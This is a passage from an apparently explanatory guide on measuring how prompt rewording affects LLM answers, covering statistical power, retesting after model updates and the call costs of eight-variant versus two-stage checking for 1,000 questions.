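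When the test uses one difference per wording, adding wordings helps more than adding repeats. With 50 customers and 100 answers per customer about each product, the test detected Ministral 8B's real preference between sneakers and boots 16% of the time with five wordings and 67% with 20. Part of the reason is that five differences have only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs, so even if all five point the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Getting below 5% takes at least six wordings.

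### After a model update

A result from this test applies only to the model version tested. In the survey experiment, Ministral 8B's answers leaned towards sneakers and Qwen3 8B's towards boots, given the same customers and wordings. Accuracy can also shift between versions with the same name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, 2026) reports differences of up to 12% between versions of GPT-4 in a case study on security research.

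Repeating or rewording the prompt also tends to correct fewer errors in newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, among tasks they can solve at all, newer models succeed more often across repeated runs on every benchmark tested except one about health. Taking a vote among repeated answers may now change almost nothing, even if it was worth the extra compute last year, and an old threshold for flagging unreliable answers may flag too few.

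Repeating the test takes less work than the first round because the team already has the labelled questions. The team should check that the labelled answers are still current, choose the threshold again, and compare the same procedures. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it also helps to rerun a small fixed set of questions regularly and track how often the prompt variants give different answers.

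### The cost for 1,000 questions

Eight variants of 1,000 questions need 8,000 answering calls, plus any calls used to write the variants (for example, one per question) and to check each variant for meaning drift. A tester can instead ask two variants first and write the other six only if the two answers disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the questions, this takes $2 \times 1{,}000 + 6 \times 250 = 3{,}500$ answering calls.

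| Calls | Eight variants for every question | Two first, six more after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing variants | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Checking variants | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| Answering | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| Total | 17,000 | 8,250 |

A fair comparison by number of calls therefore sets the full scheme against 17 repeats of the original prompt, rather than eight. Checks are usually short, so a comparison by tokens or price will favor the variants more than a comparison by calls does. Rewording only the shared instruction avoids most of the writing and checking of variants.

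The two-stage scheme saves about half the calls but misses every error that the first two variants share. These include all the persistent errors, which eight variants would also have missed, and some unstable ones that eight would have caught. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question under 60% of wordings and the right answer under the other 40%. Two random variants will both give the wrong answer 36% of the time, while all eight would do so less than 2% of the time.

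The team should also record how often the second stage runs. Mirzaei tested a method named Reflexion, in which the model tries again only if it judges its first answer to be wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all 300 of its first answers to be right, so it never tried again, and the method scored well on efficiency because it had been reduced to a single call. Similarly, if disagreement between the first two variants falls from 25% to 5% after an update, the answering calls drop to 2,300 and the procedure looks efficient. The model may have improved, or it may now repeat its mistakes more consistently. The team can find out which only by checking its answers to the labelled questions.

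Teams that can change the weights can retrain the model once for prompt robustness instead of repeating this work. But in tests by Sadrieh and Štefánik on models of up to 8 billion weights, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance after retraining.
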